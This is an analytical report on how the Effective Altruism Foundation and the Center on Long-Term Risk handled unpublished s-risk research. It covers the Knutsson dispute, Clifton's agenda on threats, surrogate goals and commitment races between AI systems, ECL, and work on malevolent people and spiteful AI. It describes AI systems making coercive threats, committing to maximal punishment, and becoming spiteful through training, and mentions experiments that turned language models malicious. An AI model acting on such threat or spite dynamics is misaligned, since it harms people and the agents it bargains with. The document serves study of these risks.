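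In December 2019, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it mentioned Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. It also said it had worked with Beckstead, one of the two people who assessed the grant, to develop the two documents on how the grant's recipient and its allies should write. These statements partly answer what Knutsson had asked in November.

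None of this shows that Open Philanthropy made the grant conditional on the guidelines. Knutsson's evidence for that was a conversation with an EAF manager, from which he gathered that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines. He also inferred from a conversation that Beckstead had been involved in the passage discouraging pessimism. He published no message that confirms either point. The refusals to answer him don't confirm them either, since an organisation may have many reasons not to correspond with a hostile critic, although a denial would have been useful if it was true.

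EAF first wrote its guidelines about four months before the grant, which is compatible with both readings. It may have acted out of conviction, since it thought many of the recommendations were worth following even if nobody reciprocated. It may also have known that Open Philanthropy was uneasy about EAF's writing and hoped to remove an obstacle. It could easily have had both motives. A grantee that knows its funder's concerns has a reason to address them, whether or not the grant agreement requires it.

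Knutsson's claim that the guidelines were binding is also hard to check. He understood from Torges that they bound anyone EAF or FRI employed or funded. The surviving text only encourages authors to follow the guidelines, and it threatens action only over violence. But EAF last revised that text after Knutsson complained, and he thought EAF might have softened the wording. He asked for the July version, or at least to know whether it had told authors to "strongly consider" citing certain works, but EAF gave him neither.

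EAF could also have limited what its staff said in public through a separate instruction, as many employers do. A rule for grantees would matter more, because EAF's fund supported independent researchers. The fund made six grants totaling $221,306 in its first application round. If Knutsson understood Torges correctly, those researchers had accepted limits on what they published in return for fairly small sums.

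### When a request becomes pressure

Knutsson said that people in general may suggest improvements to a paper at any stage, and that he was not much concerned when someone else proposed a change after the journal had accepted his. He objected to Torges's suggestion because Torges's organisation had just reached an understanding with Beckstead, who Knutsson believed would have preferred the paper edited or unpublished. Knutsson had no direct evidence of that preference.

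No one has shown that Knutsson lost anything he already had by refusing. Torges asked him only once, and FRI removed him from its website because he proposed it. But Knutsson wrote that EAF had essentially told him he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines. If that is accurate, refusing meant giving up a likely source of money, which would matter to a doctoral student in a field with few funders. Knutsson also learned, from Torges's other question that day, that a grant-maker might hear who had declined to endorse the guidelines, although Torges did ask his permission first.

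The request also came late. Knutsson had posted a draft online in September 2017, and several people connected with FRI had commented on earlier versions. EAF could have raised its concern about the title at any point in the next 22 months, when changing it would have been easy, though it may not have thought of doing so until it had written the guidelines. By late July, Knutsson would have had to go back to the publisher in the middle of production.

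Knutsson turned Torges down before hearing a proposal, so nobody outside the exchange can say how much Torges wanted to change. A sentence in the abstract saying that the paper does not recommend violence would have addressed EAF's fear without changing the argument. Removing "world destruction" from the title would have been more intrusive and probably less useful, since philosophers had been making the objection for six decades and the paper could hardly avoid describing it.

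The other two approaches are harder to judge. Vollmer said only what he might have done about a different post. Torges's message to the professor could have been a courteous warning or an attempt to change the argument, but even an attempt to change it would put little pressure on a professor who did not need EAF's money. Vollmer and colleagues did not say in the guidelines whether someone who declined to follow them could still expect a grant, which was an important omission for authors who did need the money.

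## Private workshop drafts and the public research agenda of 2019

In 2019, the year of its dispute with Knutsson, EAF circulated nine internal articles and working papers among the people who came to its workshops. It appears never to have published a list of these documents. It also gave one workshop a draft research agenda, which it began to publish online less than a month later.

### Three workshops

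*Our plans for 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of EAF's annual review, gives the basic facts about the workshops. In March, junior researchers met for two days in Berlin. In May, 21 researchers in AI safety and AI strategy met for two and a half days in the San Francisco Bay Area at a workshop called "Preventing disvalue from AI". They came from leading institutes and AI companies, including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. In November, junior and more experienced researchers met for three days in Kent. EAF gave no attendance figures for Berlin or Kent.

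The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) has not explained how it chose the participants. The web page for the Kent event, *S-risk Research Workshop*, lists spreading EAF's thinking on AI risks "among relevant researchers" as one of the aims. The May guest list suggests that EAF wanted people who could use the research in their jobs. Twenty-one people from several employers are also a fairly wide audience for anything EAF thought really dangerous.

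The May participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 on average, and estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. EAF did not explain how it weighted these averages, and people who give up several days for a workshop may be inclined to rate it highly. EAF also reported that the workshops had improved its priorities and helped it develop the agenda, and that several participants had become more involved in research relevant to s-risks.

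### What the participants received

EAF asked the Kent participants to skim the latest draft of the agenda, and said a careful reading would help with many sessions. For a few sessions, it also recommended an addendum on "non-threat s-risks", meaning s-risks that don't come from one party threatening another. EAF left this addendum out of the published agenda.

EAF also "kindly" asked participants to follow its information hazard policy for the workshop. It appears never to have published that policy, so outsiders don't know whether it restricted forwarding documents, discussing certain ideas or naming attendees. EAF may have relied mostly on goodwill for compliance, since it told participants that they "should" follow the code of conduct but used the softer wording for this policy. It could probably have published the policy without revealing anything the policy protected, as it did with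 its communication guidelines a month later.

The page listing these documents was on the open web, although EAF had plainly written it for participants, with advice on taxis and packing. A stranger could learn from it that EAF had written about s-risks that don't involve threats and considered some workshop material sensitive, but this revealed very little. Unless EAF left the page public by mistake, it can't have been trying to hide the whole subject, since it headed the page "S-risk Research Workshop". It was more likely protecting particular documents or ideas.

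The Center on Long-Term Risk has also listed six talks from the May and November events on its website. In May, Lukas Gloor spoke about the history of EAF's s-risk research, and Caspar Oesterheld spoke about surrogate goals, a way of deflecting threats. Tobias Baumann had already described this method publicly in 2017. The November talks covered bargaining in a crisis, coalitions between AI systems, malevolent people with enhanced abilities, and "dissolving suffering".

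Some of the nine papers may have been unfinished, so caution may not be the main reason they stayed private. In its review of the year, EAF said it was satisfied with its internal drafts but had fallen short of its goals for written work fit for publication "or at least for sharing with peers". EAF also invited readers of the review to contact Stefan Torges if they wanted to comment on internal drafts. This gave people outside the workshops a way to ask for drafts, though EAF presumably didn't send them to everyone who asked.

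### From draft to publication

Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics who worked part-time for EAF, was the agenda's main author. EAF posted it in instalments from mid-December 2019, and CLR dates the complete version to January 2020. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) thanked 22 people for comments on drafts, as well as the participants in the retreat and workshops.

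All four people who wrote EAF's communication guidelines are among the 22, so the people best placed to notice a breach commented on the agenda before it came out. Clifton did not mention whether anyone checked it for hazards.

Much of the agenda began as private writing. Clifton used Gloor's notes for the sections on strategy and humans who oversee AI systems, and Oesterheld's notes for the material on surrogate goals. The part on acausal reasoning, in which agents cooperate without any contact, began as a draft by Daniel Kokotajlo and Johannes Treutlein.

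Clifton also cited four unpublished working drafts, on learning between agents that can read each other's code, the exploitability of agents who consider only what their actions cause, simulations as a way to learn about other civilisations, and a bargaining model of ECL. EAF did not say whether these were among the nine workshop papers. Citing them was a form of selective disclosure, because readers learned each draft's author, title and general point but couldn't check the reasoning. This mattered most for the ECL draft, because Clifton referred readers to it for a list of open problems, and anyone who wanted to work on them had to get the draft first.

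At least one of the four drafts was not strictly secret. In October 2019, Clifton gave a talk at an effective altruism conference in London with the same title as the draft on learning.

### Threats as games

The agenda concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton wanted to prevent "cooperation failures" between actors that have such AI. These include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each party may have reason not to.

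Clifton treated nearly all of this as game theory. In one example, from the political scientist Robert Powell, two countries dispute a territory that they can't divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and all the harm from a war amounts to 20 for each side (the numbers are invented). Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the stronger country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the weaker. If both trust a computer simulation of the war and let one run of it decide who gets the territory, the values rise to 60 and 40 because each side avoids the harm of fighting.

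This suggests that rational parties should rarely need to fight over something indivisible. Clifton therefore concentrated on two other causes of war from the same literature. The parties may be unable to commit to a settlement, or they may have private information about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it.

A separate game models threats. Threatener makes a demand, Target gives in or refuses, and after a refusal Threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. Carrying it out would leave Threatener worse off and come too late to change Target's choice, so a rational Threatener would back down. Target can foresee this and refuse, which makes the threat pointless.

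The reasoning fails if Threatener has a reputation to keep up, has a humanlike willingness to punish even when doing so harms itself, or has removed its option of backing down. That last step may be easier for AI systems than for people, because they may be able to modify themselves and show each other how they work. Clifton worried about a race to make such commitments first, as in a game of chicken where each driver hurries to throw out the steering wheel before the other does.

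Surrogate goals are the agenda's most distinctive remedy for threats. In Clifton's example, Target loses 5 by giving in to a threat and 10 if Threatener carries it out. Threatener gains 5 if Target gives in and loses 2 by carrying out the threat. Target then appoints a representative that also cares about a surrogate, something Target doesn't value, and arranges for Threatener to lose only 1.9 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate. A rational Threatener will now threaten the surrogate instead. If the representative refuses and Threatener carries out the threat, Target loses nothing.

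Suppose Target and its representative would each refuse one threat in five. Without the surrogate, Target loses an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 per threat. With it, Target loses only 0.8 × 5 = 4, and Threatener's average gain rises slightly, from 3.6 to 3.62. Clifton listed several obstacles, including that Threatener has to believe the new goal is real, and that Target might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first and end up giving away far more than before.

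Clifton did not describe what Target's loss of 10 would consist of. The section on machine learning doesn't describe its losses either. In it, two AI systems agree on a joint measure of welfare, watch each other for cheating and punish it. In the harshest version, which the agenda expresses in one line of algebra, one system commits itself to making the other's results as bad as possible. A reader who had s-risks in mind would find this alarming. Clifton called it intuitively "extremely dangerous" and suggested training more forgiving punishments.

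The section on human overseers comes closest to describing an s-risk. Clifton imagined people whose powerful AI delegates act for them, and distinguished threats against the delegate's own objectives, such as its resources or its ability to keep its overseer alive and comfortable, from threats against whatever the overseer ultimately values. Clifton wrote that threats of the second type "might be much worse", but the agenda doesn't explain why. EAF's preface to the online version, which warns about threats against altruistic values, comes nearer to an explanation. If someone cares above all about preventing suffering, the obvious way to threaten their values is to threaten to cause suffering.

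Clifton was more concrete about the past, and proposed case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets. Researchers would look at what threateners gain and lose, the damage to third parties, and what makes a target vulnerable. Clifton's closest thing to a story about future machines is a pair of robots that press buttons to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

The agenda's last section, on the foundations of rational choice, is the most speculative. Clifton illustrated its part on acausal reasoning with a game based on one by Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people who can't communicate each choose whether to give every other player $2 or keep $5 for themselves. Keeping the money leaves a player $5 better off whatever the others do. But if all 20 reason alike, they get $38 each by giving and only $5 each by keeping. ECL applies the same reasoning to agents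 in distant parts of the universe. Clifton suggested that handling such problems correctly might matter even more than giving AI systems the right goals. He also cited an article on the dangers of reasoning about distant agents, but didn't describe any of those dangers.

Clifton also asked whether the research itself could do harm. A better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective and more common, which would be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. Oversimplified models of rationality may already have done damage in Cold War strategy. Clifton called these dangers a "critical research direction" and published the question along with the others.

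### What the agenda left out

EAF named several subjects that it considered very important but had not listed in the agenda "because they did not fit its scope":

- macrostrategy (large-scale questions about the course of the future) as it bears on s-risks
- nontechnical work on strategic threats
- s-risks from hatred, sadism and other malevolence
- whether and how to advocate rights for digital minds, and how to govern such minds
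- risks from genetic enhancement
- "near misses", in which an AI system's goals are close to human values but wrong in some important way
- foundational questions, such as population ethics and whether artificial consciousness is possible
- other areas, such as conflict between great powers and the governance of space

The explanation is convincing for most of the list. Sadists can cause suffering without a failed negotiation, and population ethics has little to do with bargaining between AI systems. It is less convincing for nontechnical work on threats, because the agenda already included case studies of kidnapping and extortion. Clifton also asked whether misaligned AI is more likely to be a near miss or to have goals nothing like ours, but did not spell out why this matters for s-risks. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to make anyone suffer, but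 one designed to benefit conscious beings might create a great many unhappy ones if it is wrong about what is good for them.

Still, EAF almost certainly did not leave these topics out to hide its interest in them, because it published the list. It also said it might publish an overview of research questions on macrostrategy and on s-risks from causes other than conflict. The Kent addendum probably covered some of the same questions.

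### Caution or uncertainty

Caution is one explanation for the agenda's abstract style. The agenda follows much of the advice that Vollmer and colleagues had given a few months earlier. It concentrates on practical questions, has no graphic descriptions of suffering and gives no reason to think that extinction would be good. The word "suffering" doesn't appear in the main text.

EAF and Clifton gave a different explanation. Clifton wrote that the arrival date and nature of transformative AI were so uncertain that the agenda would often discuss cooperation failures "in fairly abstract terms". When an online reader who found the passage about threats horrifying asked what kind of suffering EAF had in mind, EAF similarly replied that future technology and agents were hard to picture in enough detail. It therefore preferred to work on measures that might help in many futures, such as better ways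 of bargaining, rather than on specific scenarios.

Good evidence supports this second explanation. Clifton complained that there were few detailed descriptions of a future with misaligned AI and asked for better models of one, which someone trying to keep scenarios out of print would be unlikely to do. Clifton also named real cases where they existed, including crimes that a very cautious author might have left out. Game theorists usually write this way whatever their subject, and a paper on nuclear war may contain nothing more vivid than a table of payoffs.

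Caution might explain why "suffering" is missing, but so might the intended readers. EAF wrote the agenda mainly for people in AI safety and strategy, and secondarily for academics, and wanted it to be useful to people with many different values. Clifton told a reader that the topics mattered especially for s-risks but were also worthwhile for people who didn't focus on them. The preface to the online version discussed s-risks openly, which would have been strange if EAF had thought it dangerous to connect AI threats with suffering on a vast scale. Uncertainty about technology doesn't explain the omission, since an author can mention suffering without predicting how it will come about.

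Uncertainty and the habits of game theory therefore seem enough to explain why the agenda has so few scenarios, and the choice of readers explains the missing word at least as well as caution does. EAF's caution may be clearer from what it withheld, such as the addendum. The private papers would be a good test of whether caution also kept scenarios out of the agenda. If they describe particular s-risks in detail, EAF could imagine specific scenarios better than it suggested, and caution becomes a more likely reason for omitting them. If the papers are just as abstract, there may have been few scenarios to withhold. The titles of the talks on bargaining, coalitions and surrogate goals slightly favour the second possibility, but it is hard to judge from a title how detailed a talk was.

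## Unpublished research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, 2019 to 2026

EAF ended 2019 with a public research agenda, nine unpublished workshop papers and less finished writing than it had wanted. Its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), also had trouble finishing its writing for years. In two annual reviews, CLR attributed much of its unpublished work to worry about raising the salience of s-risks. But for particular projects, it usually gave more ordinary reasons, such as that nobody had finished writing them up.

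### What came out each year

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists nine public works for 2019. Only two, Clifton's agenda and a post by Daniel Kokotajlo on races to make commitments, dealt with conflict between AI systems, although that was the main subject of the year's research. The rest ranged from decision theory to a comparison of AI research in the United States, China and Europe, and some authors were grantees or independent researchers. EAF also sent its first research newsletter to about 70 researchers.

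The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed ten public works for 2020, five of them on bargaining or cooperation between AI systems. Even so, its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* says that its successes had mostly been in building capacity and making internal progress. The pandemic prevented its planned workshops, but staff gave talks at seven organisations, including OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy. One of the ten works, a paper by Adrian Hutter of Google on games between agents that can see how the others work, grew out of private conversations at one of the 2019 workshops.

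The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) expected to publish mainly on bargaining failures in the first half of 2021. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists twelve research reports by staff for the whole year, but only four concern conflict or cooperation between AI systems. Seven are about forecasting or general questions of how agents reason and plan. Staff also built game-theoretic models of conflict as internal tools, and hoped to use them to explain the subject to outside researchers and people at AI companies. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much of CLR's central research an outsider could read.

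In its review for 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said it had not shared with its target audiences "a significant majority" of the year's research on the causes of conflict. Those audiences were mostly other researchers in AI safety and longtermism. CLR was already sending some of them internal documents, but it had not shared most of this research with them even privately. The conflict group's public output included a series of posts on when technical work can reduce AI conflict and a paper that a major AI conference had accepted.

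Clifton reported that most of the 2023 research on commitment races and safe Pareto improvements was also non-public. The exceptions were two posts and the draft of a forthcoming paper. The center's trustees mentioned internal documents that staff sent to selected outsiders that year, and other work that staff had not yet shared but would use in later research, publish, or both.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) appears not to have published an annual review for 2024. The best substitute is the report its trustees signed in October 2025. It lists five pieces of research that staff had "published and/or worked on" during the year, so the list doesn't show how many were published. The trustees described unpublished work in almost the same words as the year before and gave an identical list of research topics. Their report is therefore weak evidence of what CLR did differently in 2024, if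 anything.

In early 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk decided to put most of its research effort into an "externally legible" programme of experiments on language models, according to its *2025 Plans*. It wanted to be known as a leader in one area and to have closer ties with AI companies. The experiments produced several public papers.

CLR's other main project in 2025 was "strategic readiness", research into when and how to act against s-risks. Taylor (2025) explained in *Summer Update 2025* that this research was needed because many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks backfire. In its review for 2025, CLR said that much of the research was still not public, but it linked to a memo summarising earlier internal work on what makes an intervention robust.

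CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the most recent item on its website in late August, lists five publications on AI personas from the first half of the year. CLR also held a workshop in February on how AI companies might make safe Pareto improvements more likely. It revised its proposals after hearing from outsiders and published a research agenda in April. Three years earlier, most of its work on safe Pareto improvements had been private.

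### The reasons CLR gave

In a footnote to its review for 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said that much of its research remained unpublished because it considered "raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful." It repeated this general reason a year later.

The footnote appears twice in the 2022 review, once for the conflict group and once for three researchers who worked on other subjects. One of the three, Tristan Cook, published models of how quickly to spend money on AI safety and of how likely a civilisation from Earth is to meet aliens. The footnote was therefore a general caution that CLR attached to its research, and it doesn't show which pieces CLR held back as hazardous.

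CLR was more specific elsewhere in its reviews:

| Year | Unpublished work | Explanation in the review |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Internal drafts | None, except that EAF had missed its goals for written output |
| 2021 | Game-theoretic models of conflict | Internal tools |
| 2022 | Most research on the causes of conflict | Much of it still in progress |
| 2022 | Much of the research on ECL | Not fully written up; some of it meant for internal use |
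| 2023 | Most research on commitment races and safe Pareto improvements | A backlog of work to turn into shareable form |
| 2025 | Much of the research on strategic readiness | Mainly supported CLR's other projects |
| 2025 | Experiments on spitefulness | None; "not yet published" |
| 2026 | A post and a benchmark on safe Pareto improvements | Unfinished; very few staff |

CLR did not describe any project in the table as too dangerous to publish. The most common explanation is that the writing was unfinished, and much of that was probably due to a shortage of staff. In 2021, for instance, research on malevolent people slowed because a key staff member was ill for most of the year. Three people left in 2023, the same year Clifton complained of "research debt".

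CLR expected to post some of its 2022 conflict research online or submit it to academic venues, and in 2023 it made turning internal progress into shareable work its main research priority for at least half a year. These plans also suggest that CLR did not consider the work it meant to share hazardous, since a group has little reason to promise the public a document it thinks is dangerous.

Hazard may still have mattered. CLR had a good reason not to name dangerous documents, since naming them would attract the attention it wanted to avoid. The explanations can also overlap. If authors have to consider how every passage might mislead or inspire someone, they take longer to finish a public version, and the delay will look like a backlog. A small group may then finish only the texts it is most comfortable publishing.

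Concern about information hazards is most likely to have affected what CLR published about the threats themselves. For 2022, Clifton's team planned more rigorous accounts of agential s-risks, those that someone causes on purpose, to inform outside researchers and teach newcomers. The closest item in the list of public work for that year is the series on when technical work can reduce AI conflict. CLR may have circulated fuller accounts privately or may not have finished them.

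So the salience worry can't account for all of the unpublished work, and CLR didn't mention it in its reviews from 2023 onwards. For 2021 and 2022, CLR said the worry accounted for "much" of the unpublished work. CLR could have made this claim checkable without exposing anything by reporting how many finished drafts it had and how many it was withholding as hazardous.

CLR also has a formal reason to publish. An older version of its transparency page listed CLR's charitable purposes, which included conducting research and publishing "the useful results thereof to the general public". The word "useful" leaves CLR plenty of discretion, particularly over half-finished work, but less over a finished result that it found useful enough to guide its own decisions.

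### ECL and acausal trade

CLR's research on acausal trade is a good test of these explanations, because people inside and outside CLR have openly discussed one version of acausal trade, ECL, since 2017. ECL relies on the idea that a very large universe probably contains many agents who make decisions much as a given person does, so her decision to help others is evidence that they will do the same.

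In an invented example, Ana wants only to reduce suffering, and a distant agent wants only to create beauty. Each can produce either 10 units of their own good or a mixture of 7 units of each good. If their choices are unrelated, Ana loses 3 units by choosing the mixture. If the other agent always chooses as Ana does, the mixture gets her 7 units nearby and 7 far away, or 14 in total, compared with 10 if both are selfish. If choosing the mixture raises the probability that the other agent does the same by *p*, Ana expects to gain 7*p* − 3 units, so an imperfect match is enough as long as *p* is above about 43%.

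The argument could have drastic consequences for a charity devoted to reducing suffering. CLR explained that people who accept it should perhaps try to satisfy a weighted sum of the values of agents across the universe, giving little weight to their own values. Cooperation between AI systems with different goals would then matter more, even if each system did exactly what its makers wanted.

FRI published this idea in full. Caspar Oesterheld's long paper, *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, is dated 10 August 2017, and he spoke about it at an effective altruism conference in London that October, according to the EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*. A later public introduction, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, calls Oesterheld's paper the best resource on the subject.

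By 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was trying to work out how much evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) should change its priorities. Kokotajlo had made progress on a model of ECL and identified the questions that determined ECL's practical importance. CLR listed his unpublished Google Doc, "ECL Big Deal?", among the year's selected output. His colleague Emery Cooper studied how to construct the compromise between different agents' values and what ECL implies for the design of AI systems. CLR said the two had "a large number of unpublished ideas to be written up".

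CLR had discussed these subjects with people at Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found the conversations fruitful. It also admitted that it had not got the work to its audience as well as it wanted, even setting aside the work meant only for internal use.

The salience worry poorly explains why "ECL Big Deal?" was kept private. CLR called the document "forthcoming", and the basic idea had been public for five years. The idea is also not specific to suffering, since agents with any values could use it. Kokotajlo had left for OpenAI early in 2022, which could easily have delayed the writing. CLR did not mention the document in its reviews for 2023 or 2025.

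Keeping the document private still had a drawback, because other people were arguing about the same question. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, written by an Open Philanthropy employee in a personal capacity, sets out what might follow from ECL. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* responds to s-risk researchers who thought ECL should change people's priorities. It accepts the argument in theory but argues that, for humans, the conditions for it to matter in practice are not met. A reader without Kokotajlo's document can't tell whether this objection answers the strongest version of CLR's case.

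CLR has made doubts about ECL public. Its website lists *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025), in which one of its own researchers suggests that an agent's decisions may be much more closely correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't.

This could reverse the result in Ana's case. Suppose there are 1,000 distant agents who share her values and 1,000 who want beauty. When Ana chooses the mixture, each agent in both groups becomes 10 percentage points more likely to choose it. Ana loses 3 units herself and expects to lose another 300 through the agents who share her values, because they produce less of what she wants. She expects to gain 700 through the others, for a net gain of 397. If the agents who share her values instead become 50 points more likely to choose the mixture, she expects to lose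 1,503 units in total and still gain only 700.

### The overseer's manual

In 2022, CLR was also doing more practical work on this subject, developing material for a hypothetical manual for people who oversee AI training. A year later, Clifton described this "overseer's manual" as one of CLR's main plans for preventing AI conflict. The manual would help overseers stop their systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining policies. Clifton thought CLR was ready to write basic recommendations, such as using safe Pareto improvements and leaving difficult bargaining questions to wiser successors.

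Clifton planned to draft the manual over the following few months, with plenty of comments from outside researchers. The trustees' report for 2024 did not mention it. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) next discussed the manual in its review for 2025, saying it had written "distillations of previous internal work" on the manual for its collaborators in acausal safety. CLR now described the manual's purpose as preventing high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade, which is narrower than Clifton's description.

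At least one of these summaries was public. In *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, DiGiovanni (2025) considers the possibility that people succeed in making very capable AI systems do what they intend. The systems would still face unfamiliar decisions, including whether and how to trade acausally, and some mistakes could be irreversible. One response is to make sure the systems become wiser before they do anything irreversible in such areas. DiGiovanni asks what kinds of wisdom this would require and which foundational topics the systems should study first.

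CLR appears never to have published the manual itself, and it has not explained why. Some caution would be understandable, because a list of the mistakes an AI system might make when bargaining could help someone trying to provoke them. But the manual is useful only if overseers read it, and CLR can't know now who all of them will be. It could send private copies to AI companies it trusts, though a public version would also reach overseers elsewhere.

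Turnover and doubt may explain the delay at least as well. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. The announcement, *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, describes Clifton's growing conviction that nobody can tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks decrease or increase expected suffering. That belief would be a good reason to hesitate before advising AI overseers, even if the advice contained no dangerous information.

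### Evaluation by outsiders

In the same footnote as the salience worry, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) acknowledged that leaving so much unpublished "makes a coherent and informative public review of our research progress difficult." Donors in particular had reason to care, because CLR was also using the 2022 review to appeal for at least $750,000.

At the end of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was planning to ask outside experts to judge the quality and impact of its research, and considering surveys, interviews and detailed assessments of particular pieces. A year later, it reported that it still did not systematically evaluate its research. CLR called this "not ideal" and attributed it to a lack of capacity, adding that its unusual priorities made the problem hard to solve.

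From 2022, CLR described a simpler approach of submitting articles to journals and conferences and asking relevant outside researchers to comment on drafts. The trustees described the same approach for 2023 and 2024. Journal referees are independent of CLR but see only what it submits. CLR can show private readers more, but it chooses them and doesn't usually publish their comments. Donors therefore can't rely on either group to tell them how good the unpublished research is as a whole.

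CLR also published testimonials from people who knew its work well. Kokotajlo wrote that the best thinking on s-risks and AI cooperation happened there, but he had worked at CLR until that year. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he was glad someone was doing CLR's job. He thought it had occasionally made "small amounts of legible-to-me progress", but also that it spent effort on obvious dead ends. Outsiders who haven't read the unpublished work can't judge whether he was right about it.

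Publishing sometimes brought useful scrutiny. Cook wrote his report on alien civilisations mainly to inform CLR's own priorities, but S. Jay Olson, a researcher in the field, cited it and called it "fascinating and complete", and the economist Robin Hanson encouraged Cook to publish academically. CLR's posts on AI conflict, however, drew little engagement online, although outside researchers had praised the drafts. For a specialised subject, a few well-chosen readers may provide more criticism than an open forum.

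The February 2026 workshop is the clearest case of private comments improving a public text. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the outside participants stressed the need to clarify concepts and test AI models for unambiguously bad behaviour. Two months later, CLR published the agenda, with conceptual work and evaluations as two of its three main lines of research.

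## Research on malevolent people and malicious AI systems

The clearest agential s-risk comes from a person or machine that wants others to suffer, though an extortionist can also cause suffering without enjoying it. CLR has studied this desire since 2020, at first in people and later mostly in AI systems. CLR helped publish experiments that turned ordinary language models malicious, but at the end of 2025 it had not published related experiments on spite.

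### The 2020 essay on malevolent people

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Althaus and Baumann argued that people with extreme levels of these traits often reach power, as Hitler, Stalin and Mao did, and that their personalities contributed to some of history's worst atrocities. Advanced technology could make such rule permanent, because a dictator with obedient AI and an uploaded mind might never die or lose power. Nobody could then restrain any sadistic tendencies the dictator had.

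The historical evidence is the weakest part of the argument. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and political chaos may produce both cruel leaders and atrocities. Althaus and Baumann raised both problems themselves and called the evidence that malevolent leaders increase wider dangers, such as arms races, "fairly weak".

Althaus and Baumann described how Hitler had the hanging of the 1944 plotters filmed and watched the film repeatedly. EAF's guidelines allowed graphic detail where the main point needed it, and this detail is evidence of sadism. But Althaus and Baumann wrote only one sentence about how a sadist might use future technology to cause suffering on a new scale, and they didn't describe the suffering.

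Most of the concrete detail concerns prevention. They wanted character tests that a clever liar couldn't beat, perhaps based on brain scans, for people such as heads of government. They also suggested screening anyone whose brain might become the basis for a digital copy, and anyone whose feedback would shape a powerful AI system. They thought that if parents ever select embryos for personality, it would be important to select against the most extreme dark traits, for instance by excluding embryos whose genetic scores for those traits fall in the top 1%.

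Althaus and Baumann worried that nearly all of this could be misused. A government could use a test for psychopathy to discredit opponents, or breed obedient citizens by selecting against rebelliousness and calling it "antisocial tendencies". They still published, although they wrote that they were "treading dangerous waters" and that merely mentioning selection for personality might inspire misuse. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard.

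They did think it premature to campaign publicly for genetic selection against malevolence. Their limit on promotion is unclear, because in the same section they suggested persuading genetic-testing companies to offer personality tests and persuading sperm banks to display donors' results. But an essay for effective altruists reaches far fewer people than a public campaign.

Althaus and Baumann didn't say in the main text that they had withheld anything for safety reasons. They came closest in a footnote, where they warned that using criminal records to study the genetics of malevolence could "cause great harm in numerous ways." They didn't list the ways, but they may have just wanted to keep the footnote short.

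The essay also had the kind of review that EAF recommended. Althaus had co-written the communication guidelines with Vollmer, Torges and Gloor, who all commented on drafts of the essay. They evidently did not think that caution about s-risks ruled out publishing a long essay about sadists.

The essay won second place and $500 among the Effective Altruism Forum's posts for April 2020, as Gertler (2020) announced in *EA Forum Prize*. Forum users later voted it one of the best posts of the movement's first decade. The careers charity 80,000 Hours draws on the essay in its profile of the problem, *Risks from malevolent actors*, and rates the area "Sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. Other writers took up the subject, and the EA Forum's list of posts on it, also titled *Risks from malevolent actors*, includes several on how to define and measure malevolence.

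Publication also exposed a gap in the proposal. Readers worried about witch hunts, and one asked what would happen to an ordinary person who scored badly on a test for malevolence. One of the authors conceded that the essay had not been clear enough about this. He thought the results should generally stay private and should bar people only from very influential positions, such as running a leading AI company. Twelve people had commented on the essay before publication, but this safeguard became clear only in the public discussion.

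### From malevolent people to spiteful AI

Althaus and Baumann had briefly noted that AI systems might develop something like malevolence if it helped them during training. In 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk explored this idea internally by investigating how "preferences to create suffering" could arise in transformative AI. It planned to publish parts of its further work on malevolence in 2021, including a post introducing that idea, but a researcher's illness then slowed the work.

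The closest match to the promised post is *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published nearly three years after the promise. CLR did not identify it as the promised post, and its subject is slightly different. CLR calls an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself, so a system that punishes cheats purely to deter cheating isn't spiteful. A spiteful agent may be hostile to everyone, a particular group, or only those it thinks have wronged it.

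Spite makes destructive conflict more attractive. Suppose two AI systems would each lose 20 units in a fight. A self-interested system counts this as a loss of 20, but a spiteful one that values each unit its rival loses as a gain of half a unit counts it as a loss of only 10, so it has less reason to settle.

CLR described four ways in which training might produce spite:

- Spite can work as a commitment. If others believe that a system will fight at great cost to itself, they may give in to its demands.
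- Harming others can be a direct route to a high score, for instance when developers keep only the best performer in a group.
- A system may copy vengeful behaviour from people, or infer from their feedback that they want it.
- A system may generalise badly from something harmless in its training.

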